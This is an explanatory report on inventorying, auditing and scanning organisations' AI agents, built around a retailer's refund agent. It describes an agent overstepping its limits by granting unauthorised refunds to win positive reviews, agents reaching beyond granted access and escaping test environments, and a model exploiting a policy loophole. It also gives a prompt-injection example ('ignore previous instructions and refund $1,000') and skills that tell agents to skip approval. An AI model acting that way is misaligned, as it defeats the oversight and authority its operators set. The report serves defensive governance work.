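# Inventories, audit logs, action blocking and code scanning for fleets of AI agents

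## What AI agents do in an organisation and what their owner needs to know

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. For example, a system that reads a complaint, looks up the order and refunds the customer is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the shop's refund policy is not. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* (May 2026), written with agencies from Australia, the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as relying on large language models to reason, plan, make decisions and act without a person stepping in. The Australian edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), adds that other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value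 processes, may carry less risk.

Organisations use agents to answer customers, manage calendars, draft policy documents, sift security information, and write and release software. An organisation's fleet is all the agents running in it or on its behalf, whoever built them. The fleet's owner needs to know which agents are running, what each one did, and whether any exceeded its authority. A register can show which agents exist, and a log can show what they did. To judge whether an agent exceeded its authority, the owner needs to compare the log with a statement of what the organisation had permitted.

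### One support ticket, step by step

A retailer might use an agent to handle support tickets. A customer writes that an $80 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the text of the ticket, the retailer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model has no direct connection to the retailer's systems, so it returns a tool call, a structured request to do one thing, in this case to fetch the customer's order from the database. The harness runs the query and passes the result back, and the model produces its next request.

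*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a very similar task. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 (presumably dollars; the guide gives no currency) and send a confirmation. With the order lookup, the lamp example therefore takes four tool calls. The loop usually ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. It can also end on an error or at a maximum number of turns, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*.

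OpenAI sorts tools into those that fetch data, those that take an action, and other agents that serve as tools. It advises builders to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change can be undone, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. By those measures, a tool that issues refunds deserves far more attention than one that looks up orders.

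The database and the payment system both require a credential, which is a password, key or token that they accept as proof that the caller is allowed access. If the credential is valid for refunds, the payment system issues the refund without checking whether the lamp was broken or what the refund policy allows.

The retailer may not have written all of this itself. It may have installed a skill, which is a package of instructions, often with code, for doing a particular task. A returns skill might contain the steps for handling a return and a script for calculating partial refunds. The refund tool may come from a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents over a shared protocol, most often the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National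 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes MCP as a consistent way for models and agents to discover, reach and use outside tools, data and services.

Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the systems after the run. A flight-booking agent may end its run with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. An auditor of the lamp refund likewise has reason to check the payment ledger as well as the agent's closing message.

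### Access and authority

Suppose the next ticket concerns a jacket, and the agent refunds $240. The retailer lets the agent refund up to $100 and requires a supervisor's approval for anything larger. But the agent's credential belongs to the finance team's account, which has no such limit, so the payment goes through. The log entry is complete and accurate, with the time, agent, order number, amount and result. The refund is unauthorised even though there is no technical fault.

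An agent's access is what its credentials make possible, while its authority is what somebody has permitted it to do, on which systems and for whom. Authority is nearly always narrower. The log entry for the jacket doesn't by itself show whether the refund was authorised, because the entry could have been identical if a supervisor had approved an exception for this customer that morning. An $80 refund is also outside the agent's authority if the agent skipped the identity check or paid somebody other than the buyer, so the amount is not the only thing to check.

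One remedy is to make the credential as narrow as the authority. This works well for a limit on the refund amount, because the payment system then rejects the $240 refund. It is harder to write a permission setting for other parts of a refund policy, such as whether the lamp was really broken or whether a loyal customer deserves an exception. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues put open questions about this problem to the public. They asked how to give an agent only the permissions its job needs when nobody can fully predict what actions the job will require, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action.

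Banks face the same gap with agents that shop for consumers. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a payments industry conference. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information presented to each participant, and the parties can consult these records in a dispute. The records don't help when the agent buys something its user did not approve, as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out. In customer service, an agent granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews, according to Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which retells a CNBC report.

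Sometimes a policy is unclear about what an agent may do. In a flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy it had to follow. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged that it had found a better solution for the user. An airline whose policy had such a loophole might well disagree. Somebody would have to decide what the policy was meant to allow, because even a perfect log of the tool calls would only show what the agent did.

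### How agents differ from staff and from ordinary software

Auditors cannot safely assume that each AI agent has its own account, as they would for staff. They also cannot safely assume, as they would for ordinary software, that the same code does the same thing each time or that there is a record of when somebody changed it.

People commonly lend agents the credentials for their personal and work accounts, according to Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post about agent identity. If the support agent uses a clerk's login, the payment log records the agent's $240 refund as the clerk's. The problem is worst when an agent runs on an employee's own computer under that employee's account, because it can then reach everything the employee can, and other systems cannot tell the two apart. The organisation loses non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something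 in a way that person cannot later deny.

Long-lived keys add to the problem because anyone who holds one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

Agents also start other agents. In an example from OpenAI, a triage agent receives a customer's message about a purchase and hands it to an order-management agent that has the refund tool. The handover includes the latest state of the conversation. It also has to include the limits on what the agents may do for this customer, or the second agent can do whatever its own credential allows. NIST points to emerging specifications for passing authorisation down such a chain and narrowing it at each step. Many agents are also short-lived, so the one that issued a refund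 may no longer exist when an auditor asks about the refund.

A conventional refund program follows steps that a programmer wrote, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, and they vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, which will succeed in three runs out of three only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). In *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of trust and security in systems of several agents, Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) conclude that this randomness hinders traceability, verification and compliance auditing. Re-running the jacket ticket might produce a different refund or none, so an auditor who wants to find out what happened has to rely on the record made at the time.

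The systems an agent touches also vary. Given a broad goal, an agent may try several ways to reach it, and NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting whole datasets. Narrow access reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because an agent may find a forgotten credential or exploit a weakness, and so gain more access than it was given. In 2026, agents at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and into other systems.

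Finally, agents take in outside material while they work. An ordinary program changes when somebody installs an update, but an agent may load a new skill or connect to another tool server halfway through a task, so a morning review of its abilities can be out of date by the afternoon. Plain text can also change its behaviour. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in material that the agent will read. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. If such an attack succeeded against the retailer, a log of tool calls alone would show the right agent using its own credential and its usual refund tool. An investigator could find the cause in the text of the ticket only if the retailer had kept the ticket with the log.

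### Dividing up the work

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents, with contributions from researchers, AI developers and government bodies. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while the agent is running and afterwards.

The principle divides the work among the parties, and those who develop an agent build its logging. The logs must record the inputs, the tool calls with their parameters, the outputs and the outcomes. They must also record the agent's reasoning: how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Developers also give users a way to inspect what the agent did on their behalf.

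Those who deploy the agent, such as the retailer, adapt the logging to their own circumstances. They protect the logs, make them tamper-evident so that later changes can be detected, and use monitoring and alerts to support their response to incidents. When several agents work together, the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that passes work between agents) is responsible for keeping their records coherent.

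If the retailer buys the triage agent from a helpdesk company and builds the refund agent itself, the record of one $240 refund is split between two companies' logs. The principle makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for ensuring that the entries can be matched. That operator might be the retailer, the helpdesk company or a cloud provider. A company that builds, deploys and connects its own agents has all the duties that the principle divides.

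The principles are not law and are presented as exploratory. Auditability also deals mainly with what an agent did. A companion principle, traceable identity, covers whom the agent acted for and with what authorisation, and an auditor of the jacket refund would need both. The engineering is also unsettled. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask, among other things, how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorisation.

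An organisation starts by finding and registering its agents, because it can't log or stop agents it doesn't know about. It then scans third-party skills, tool servers and packages, ideally before the agents load them. It also has to log what the agents do and keep the logs intact. It can check tool calls before the harness carries them out, using fixed rules, a person's approval or a second AI model that judges each action. Some unauthorised actions will get past these checks, so somebody also has to search the logs for them. When a search or an alert reveals one, the responder uses the register to find out who owns the agent and which credentials to revoke.

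## Finding the agents in use and keeping a register of them

A register of agents, or inventory, is an organisation's record of every agent it runs, with each agent's owner, identity, access and state. The team that built or bought an agent can declare it, or somebody can search for agents and add the ones they find. Declaration usually gives better information because the builder knows what the agent is for, but it depends on builders declaring their agents.

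A shadow agent is an agent that runs without being in the register. Some builders don't think of what they have made as an agent. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security research, gives the examples of a plug-in, a no-code workflow, a feature switched on in an online service, and a quick script that suddenly gains access to several systems.

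### Where undeclared agents leave evidence

An agent needs a model, a computer to run on and access to the systems it works with, and using each of these leaves records. Suppose someone in the retailer's finance department has built a refund agent without telling IT.

One place to look for agents is the identity system, which checks logins and issues access tokens. Its records list service accounts (accounts for programs) and the permissions staff have given outside applications. If an employee has allowed an unfamiliar application to read and send their email, the record shows who agreed to it and when. But if the refund agent uses the finance team's login, the records show only the finance team signing in. Strata, an identity software company, commissioned a survey of 285 IT and security professionals and reports that teams share human credentials and tokens with agents. In another commissioned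 survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity.

Network traffic can reveal agents that use someone else's login, because most agents call a model over the internet. Firewall records show which machines contact a model provider, though encryption usually hides what they send. Some organisations route their model calls through a gateway, a service that holds the provider's keys and forwards each request. Software at the gateway can read the requests and pick out those that offer the model a list of tools, which suggests they come from an agent and not just a chatbot. Traffic records miss agents that use a model on the same machine, and most agents inside online services, because the vendor's own servers call the model. They may also miss agents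 on a laptop connected to a home network, unless the laptop has the organisation's security software. Microsoft (2026) has extended the network controls in Entra, its identity and access product, to agents on staff devices, partly to identify unapproved use of AI.

Security software on staff computers can also look for the agents themselves. In May 2026 Microsoft announced a search for agents on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install on their own machines. It planned to add the coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code later. Customers in an early-access programme could see which devices ran OpenClaw and block common ways of running it. Microsoft also planned a June preview listing each agent's tool servers, its associated identities and the cloud resources those identities could reach. An investigator could use that list to estimate how much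 damage an agent might do. A search for known products is likely to miss a script that an employee wrote, because it looks much like any other program. The search also can't cover personal computers that the organisation doesn't manage.

Organizations can look for agents in the cloud through the control plane, the interface customers use to create, change and delete servers and other resources. Its list of resources is fairly complete, but it doesn't always show what each resource is for. The Agent Registry from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, can detect agents that run on AgentCore, the company's service for hosting agents. An agent on an ordinary rented server would appear in the control plane's list only as a server. Automatic detection also produces false positives. According to AWS's documentation, it labels everything on an AgentCore runtime as an agent because it can't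 distinguish an agent from a stand-alone tool server.

Office suites and low-code tools, in which staff build automations from ready-made steps, have their own administrators' pages and logs. According to Microsoft, the Microsoft 365 admin center lists the agents integrated with the company's Copilot assistant, along with their capabilities, data sources and permissions. A firewall record can't show as much about an agent. But each page covers only one vendor's products, so an organisation that subscribes to 40 online services may have 40 pages to check. A search for new automations can also miss an old one if somebody has recently added an AI step to it.

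The finance department's refund agent might leave traces such as refunds at 3 a.m. under the team's login, regular calls to a model from one server, and a charge for that server that nobody in IT recognises. Each could have another explanation, but together they are a good reason to ask the finance department what it is running.

### What a register entry contains

No standard list of fields exists yet. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked which metadata an agent's identity needs. The table lists nine fields that an auditor or incident responder would probably want, filled in for the retailer's official refund agent.

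| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who is responsible for the agent and can decide to stop it? | Head of customer service; the deputy head when she is away |
| Purpose | What job does the organisation want it to do? | Settle refund requests for damaged or missing goods |
| Model | Which model chooses the actions, and who supplies it? | A hosted model from an outside provider, release of 14 September 2026 |
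| Tools | What can it do in other systems? | Look up orders, verify customers, issue refunds, send email |
| Data | What information can it read or pass on? | Names, email addresses and order histories; no card numbers |
| Agent identity | Under which account do its actions appear? | Service account "refund-agent", which no other agent or person uses |
| Authority | What may it do, for whom and up to what limit? | Refund the verified buyer up to $100; a supervisor must approve anything larger |
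| Version | Which instructions and code did it run on a given date? | Version 3.2, in use since 2 November 2026 |
| Lifecycle state | Should it be running at all? | Approved and in use; next review on 1 February 2027 |

An auditor can compare the authority field with the agent's tools and identity. If the refund tool accepts any amount from this account, the agent's access is wider than its authority, and the retailer can fix that before the agent issues an unauthorized refund, such as $240 for a jacket.

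The version field can become outdated because AWS copies an agent's version number into a new record when it detects the agent, but doesn't update the number when the version later changes. Unless somebody edits the record, an auditor could blame a December refund on instructions that the retailer replaced in October. The model needs its own field because a new model can change an agent's behaviour even if the retailer's instructions and code stay the same. The skills and packages that an agent loads also belong in the inventory, usually as a separate list.

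In AWS Agent Registry, a record's lifecycle state can be draft, pending approval, approved, rejected or deprecated. Staff who search the catalogue see only approved records, so rejecting a record hides the agent from colleagues looking for something to reuse. The launch post from AWS presents central enforcement of policy on calls to agents as a future feature. Until that is available, somebody has to stop the rejected agent separately.

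### Why each agent needs its own identity

Suppose the refund agent, an agent that pays suppliers and an agent that corrects accounting errors all use the finance account. If an unexplained $240 payment appears, the payment system's log doesn't show which of them made it. The account must have enough access for all three jobs, so the refund agent can also pay suppliers. If the retailer revokes the credential to stop one agent, the other two stop as well.

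The joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, so that other systems can recognise it and grant it permissions. It also advises organisations to link each agent's identity to authorised roles, periodically compare the register with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that is not in the register.

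The denial rule gives builders a strong reason to register their agents, since an unregistered agent can't get into the organisation's systems under its own identity. It doesn't stop the agent in the finance department, because that agent uses a valid staff login. If registration takes weeks, the rule might encourage staff to lend agents their passwords. The organisation would therefore still need to search for shadow agents.

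A separate identity also doesn't prove that an agent was behaving as its owner intended. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The audit logs look legitimate because the payments come from a trusted agent. The guidance recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. That would catch tampering with the agent's code, but it might miss an attack that works through text the agent reads.

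NIST is planning a project to show how existing standards could be applied to agent identity. One candidate is SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities. Another is SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, which could help an organisation close all of an agent's accounts when it retires the agent. The project would start with agents inside enterprises and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

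The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. NIST has not yet published its planned practice guide. In a post that draws on the comments, it describes many of the problems as the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades.

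### Subagents and orphaned agents

Some agents run too briefly for a register to keep up with. The refund agent might start a subagent that examines a customer's photograph of the broken lamp and finishes in 20 seconds. A nightly comparison between the register and the running agents would almost certainly miss it. The joint guidance warns that agents may start subagents in ways that operators can't always see.

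If a subagent uses its parent's credential, other systems record its actions as the parent's. A temporary identity would distinguish the subagent from its parent, but could fill the register with thousands of entries for agents that no longer exist. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or depend on the task. Fixed metadata is easier to look up a year later, while task-dependent metadata could show what a particular subagent was allowed to do. AWS creates one record for each runtime it detects, so subagents inside a runtime share an entry. An investigator needs the action log to tell them apart. The joint guidance would also bar agents from delegating work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

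Orphaned agents have the opposite problem of lasting too long. An agent is orphaned when its owner leaves or changes jobs and nobody takes over responsibility for it. An agent that works through an employee's account will probably lose access when the organisation closes that account, but one with its own account can keep running for years. A separate account makes an agent easier to trace, but it also makes it more important that the agent has an owner who will retire it.

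Microsoft's register flags agents whose creators have left the organisation and lets an administrator assign a new owner. It may miss agents whose owners have moved to another team and are still listed as active employees. Regular reviews could catch those cases if the reviewer asks the named owner whether the agent is still needed.

Few organisations appear to have a routine for retiring agents. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report commissioned by the security company Token Security, found that 59% of respondents reported clear documentation of what their agents were for and 68% reviewed permissions. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully. Shadow agents are even less likely to be listed for retirement.

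### How three products fill the register

In the preview version of AWS Agent Registry, people declared agents and tools themselves, either by entering records by hand or by giving the registry the web address of an agent or tool server, from which it fetched a description. The general release on 31 August 2026 added automatic detection across all of an organisation's AWS accounts. An administrator sets it up centrally, without installing anything in the individual accounts. The first search can take up to 20 minutes, and after that the registry adds new agents as teams deploy them.

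Automatic detection records little about an agent. The agent's display name doesn't carry over, so the record is named with an account number, a region and a resource number. It includes the agent's web address, its protocol, a link to the source and, if there is one, the agent's workload identity. It omits some of the settings that control who may call the agent. A person has to find out what the agent is for and who is responsible for it, which its builder could have declared in a minute.

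AWS says in its launch post that automatic detection avoids shadow agents, but it only finds agents running on AgentCore. Detecting agents on AWS's general-purpose servers and container services, or outside AWS, is on the roadmap. Someone trying out an agent quickly might well use an ordinary server, where detection would currently miss it. Detection also works one region at a time, and the registry was available in five regions at its release.

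AWS removes a detected agent's record from its registry when a team deletes the agent or the account leaves the organisation. This suits developers, who only want to see agents they can use. But if an agent issued a refund in October, someone investigating it in December may find the agent's record gone. AWS CloudTrail logs actions taken on the registry, so it may still hold part of the history.

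Microsoft also started mainly with agents it had been told about. When it announced Agent 365 in November 2025, it described a registry of agents that had an Entra Agent ID or that administrators chose to register, and promised to add shadow agents soon (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft describes Entra Agent ID as a way to manage agents' identities and access much as an organisation does for employees. Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026. Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) gives the same date for the retirement of the separate registry pages in Entra, so Agent 365 holds the register and Entra Agent ID supplies the identities.

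The move meant that customers who had registered agents through the old programming interface would have to register them again through its replacement, according to Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*. An organisation could lose entries when re-registering, particularly for agents whose owners have left.

Agent 365 covers more kinds of agent than AWS's automatic detection. Agents from partner companies such as Zendesk and Egnyte can be added to the register without integration work by the customer's IT staff. Microsoft's security software looks for agents on Windows computers, and Agent 365 can connect to Amazon's and Google's agent platforms to import agents from them. Much of this discovery was still in preview in May 2026. An agent that an employee runs on an unmanaged personal computer would remain hard to find.

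Token Security sells a product that is meant to work across vendors. In *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, a post on the company's website, Simko (2026) writes that the product automatically finds every agent, tool server and non-human identity in a customer's cloud accounts, online services and internal tools. The post gives no detection rates to support this broad claim. The product also analyses identity data and activity logs to work out who owns an agent, what it can reach and what it is trying to do.

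This could be very useful for an agent that nobody declared. But a purpose inferred from an agent's past behaviour is a poor standard for judging that behaviour. If the refund agent has been paying $240 refunds for months, the analysis might treat large refunds as part of its job. Somebody at the retailer still has to state what the agent is allowed to do.

Among other companies, Okta approaches the problem through identity, ServiceNow through compliance, and Kong through API management. The AI Economy's *AWS Unveils Agent Registry to Bring Order to Enterprise AI Sprawl* predicts that organisations will use several of these products together. The refund agent could then have an entry in each, and staff would need a common identifier to avoid counting it as three agents.

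### How common shadow agents are

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 68% of survey respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. 41% of all respondents had done so more than once, and 65% had experienced at least one incident related to an AI agent. The Alliance ran the survey online in January 2026 and analysed 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells a product for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

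Those 418 people were volunteers, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer questions about them. The 65% could therefore be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is about five percentage points. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be the page that invited people to take part, advertised about 29 questions in five minutes and a chance to win a gift card or earphones. At roughly ten seconds per question, respondents were presumably answering from memory rather than from an inventory. The percentages also count respondents rather than companies, and nothing in the press release rules out several respondents working for the same company.

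According to the press release's headline, 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but the survey found that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents during the year. Once discovered, those agents were no longer unknown to the security team. The Alliance's article on the survey also counts the discovery of a "workflow", which may be a broader category than an agent. A respondent who found one forgotten automation counts the same as one who found 200 agents with access to customer data.

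The Alliance and Token Security both treat the 68% and the 82% as evidence of misplaced confidence. If everybody answered both questions, at least 50% of respondents (68 + 82 − 100) reported high confidence and had also found an unknown agent. Some of them may have been overconfident, but others may have had good reason for their confidence, because teams with good search tools find agents that other teams would miss, and organisations that never look for shadow agents will report finding none.

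The figure for incidents has a similar weakness, since the press release doesn't define an incident, which could be anything from a wrong calendar entry to a stolen database. The reported effects include data exposure (61%) and financial losses (35%). These percentages probably refer only to respondents who had an incident, because the Alliance adds that nobody reported having no business impact. If so, about 23% of all respondents had financial losses (35% of 65%), rather than the "one in three enterprises" in Simko's post.

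The survey is good evidence that many security staff have come across agents they did not know about, but it can't establish how many organisations have shadow agents or what share of a typical fleet they make up. Its answers about where the agents turned up may be more useful for planning a search. Respondents most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%). Online services with built-in automation and workflows created by developers each accounted for 40%. A search limited to well-known agents on staff laptops would miss many of these.

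## How third-party skills, tool servers and packages are scanned

A register can show which skills, tool servers and packages an agent loads, but not whether they are safe. Suppose the retailer wants to replace its own returns skill with one from ClawHub, a public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Researchers have found malicious skills there. With that skill, the refund agent would follow a stranger's instructions while using the retailer's credentials, so the retailer should scan the skill before the agent loads it.

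### What has to be scanned

A skill's main file contains plain-language instructions. The returns skill's refund script may also use packages from a public registry such as PyPI, where developers publish Python software. If the skill relies on a tool server, the server sends the agent a description of each tool. Agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, as Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study of 67,453 ClawHub skills.

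All of this can change after the retailer installs the skill. Researchers at the security company Snyk describe a skill that checks a website every few hours for a new version of its own instructions, so whoever runs the website can change what the agents do without anyone reviewing the change (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*).

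A scanner built only for code looks for things like commands that delete files or functions that open network connections. The sentence "email a copy of every refund to this address" contains neither, but an agent with an email tool may follow it. The agent doesn't produce the harmful tool call until long after the scan.

The same sentence can be proper in one skill and harmful in another, so searching for suspicious sentences is not enough to identify harmful skills. An accounting skill might have good reason to forward refund details, while a skill for calculating postage would not. In the ClawHub data, NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector warned about data leaving the system for 1,196 skills that the marketplace's automated review judged clean (about 3% of the clean skills) and 996 that it judged suspicious (about 4%), so the warning alone does little to distinguish dangerous skills from safe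 ones.

### One skill through six checks

The retailer can start by checking who published the returns skill and whether its files match the publisher's signature, a cryptographic code that stops matching if anyone alters them. This takes almost no computing time, but it only works if publishers sign their skills, and ClawHub had only proposed signing when Koc and colleagues wrote. Cisco's *Skill scanner* documentation classes an unsigned skill from an unknown signer as a low-severity finding.

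A signature shows where a skill came from, but a trusted publisher can still release a risky skill. Koc and colleagues describe a well-known OpenClaw maintainer's television controller, which could receive commands through channels that were not properly disclosed. Popularity is even weaker evidence of safety, because publishers can inflate download counts.

The scanner can then compare the skill's files with known malware. ClawHub uses VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines with reputation data on websites. Looking up a file by its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, is quick and takes little computing power. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector, which analyses instructions and declared permissions, flagged only 14. The model that gave ClawHub's verdicts received both scanners' results, so these counts aren't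 an independent test of either scanner. But the difference is consistent with what the scanners inspect, since antivirus engines are good at recognising malicious programs but can't detect when a skill requests too much authority. They may also miss a new malicious file that nobody has reported.

Pattern rules match suspicious text and code, such as a password written into a file or a command that downloads a program and runs it. Some scanners also trace data through the code. They could detect that the refund script reads a customer's address and sends it to an outside server, but not whether that server belongs to the retailer's courier. *SkillsMetric* (2026), a study of the limits of pattern rules, reports that they can scan more than 100 skills a second. According to *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which reviews earlier scanners, rules work well when an attack leaves traces in the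 structure of the files and less well when the harm lies in the meaning of the instructions.

The packages that the script uses need their own check. A scanner can look up each one in OSV, a public database of known vulnerabilities and malicious releases. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026) records that version 0.9.120 of that Python package contained a program that steals credentials. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, a comparison of two products, lists an OSV lookup as covering supply-chain attacks and a VirusTotal hash check as partially covering them. The OSV lookup takes little effort, but it needs the exact version number and can't find a malicious release until somebody reports it, so it offers no protection during the first hours of a new attack.

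A language model can read the instructions, scripts and tool descriptions together and judge whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. It might flag a returns skill that needs access to payroll. Snyk's scanner combines fixed rules with several models, each with its own instructions. Cisco's scanner uses rules, and can add a language model and a step that compares the findings of all its engines to remove false alarms.

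Scanning skills with a model is much slower than scanning them with rules, at about one skill a second in *SkillsMetric*. The study proposes using models only for the roughly 2% of skills that rules can't confidently classify, which would cut the cost about fiftyfold. This approach relies on the rules classifying the other 98% correctly, but rules tend to miss harmful instructions written in plain language.

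Published accuracy figures for these scanners can be misleading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's most serious categories of check each caught between 90% and 100% of confirmed malicious skills, and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills from another marketplace. But the researchers found the malicious skills by checking ones that their scanner had already flagged, so the test left out any malicious skill that the scanner had missed.

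*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested scanners on instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent to go ahead without approval. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA together caught about half of these instructions, and only 28% of the scanners' flags were correct. In most configurations, 23% to 29% of the flags were for instructions that tighten oversight. A scanner could therefore flag the retailer's rule that a supervisor must approve refunds above $100. The study found that the scanners were limited mainly by the question they asked the model rather than by the model, so better instructions might help more than a newer model. According to OSV, attackers have also planted text intended to stop model-based scanners from analysing a package.

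Finally, the retailer can run the skill in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and record its tool calls, network connections and file changes. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate check, but say its expense makes it hard to apply to a whole marketplace. It can also miss behaviour that doesn't occur during the test. If the returns skill does something harmful only with orders above $1,000, a test with an order for an $80 lamp won't reveal it.

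The result may not apply to another agent either. *AgentTrap* (2026), a study of how agents handle malicious skills, concludes that scanning files can't establish whether a particular combination of model, software and environment will do so safely. A sandbox test covers one such combination, so the retailer would have reason to repeat the test when it changes the refund agent's model.

### Deep code review by frontier models

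The most capable models can also search a package's code for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, describes how the company used Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not then released to the public, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

Outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical in severity. Nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used the model on its own systems and found 2,000 bugs, with a false-positive rate that its team considered better than that of human testers.

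Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high-severity or critical flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic attributes the low number partly to the 90 days that maintainers normally get before disclosure, and partly to their lack of time. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the figures.

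For the retailer, a deep review would make most sense for a few important components, such as the tool server that issues refunds. The figures cover vulnerabilities, which are mostly honest mistakes, so they don't measure how well the model would recognise malicious code. A review may also find real flaws in other people's software, which the retailer would have to avoid or work around until somebody fixes them. Anthropic has committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts.

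### When scanners disagree

ClawHub's *Openclaw Sec*, a published audit of a skill that adds security checks to an agent, shows how scan results can differ for the same skill. All 58 antivirus engines passed it, but ClawScan, the marketplace's own review system, required a human review because it detected phrases typical of prompt injection. That detection overrode the result from ClawScan's language model, which had classified the skill as benign.

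A security skill may well contain such phrases because it has to detect them, so this could be a false alarm. The antivirus result can't confirm that, because those engines check for malware, not for instructions that might mislead an agent. ClawScan, which did not run the skill, also listed six low-risk concerns, including an unknown source and an example setting that lets named users bypass the checks. A reviewer would have to find out what the phrases are for and whether the code matches its description.

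*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, a skill for sending voice messages that gave an access token (a kind of temporary key) to a script in a way that could expose it. Snyk's scanner rated this a high-severity risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector passed the skill with a medium-severity finding about missing warnings to users, and two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

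Across 386 marketplace skills, four scanners reported 773 distinct pairs of skill and risk type, and 79.9% of these pairs were each reported by only one scanner. Some of this disagreement comes from labeling. In one case, two scanners described the same installation command, but one result counted as tampering with dependencies and the other as running code. The 79.9% therefore overstates how often one scanner found a problem that the others missed. Gao and colleagues warn against relying on agreement between scanners, because scanners that look for the same things can all miss the same threat.

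### What happens after a verdict

An organisation needs rules for turning these results into decisions. DefenseClaw, an open-source program from Cisco, applies such rules to skills for OpenClaw and several coding agents. According to Cisco's *Setup skill scanner*, when somebody installs or updates a skill, DefenseClaw moves it to a quarantine folder and scans it. If the result is acceptable under the organisation's policy, DefenseClaw releases the skill. Otherwise, the skill stays in quarantine and DefenseClaw records the event.

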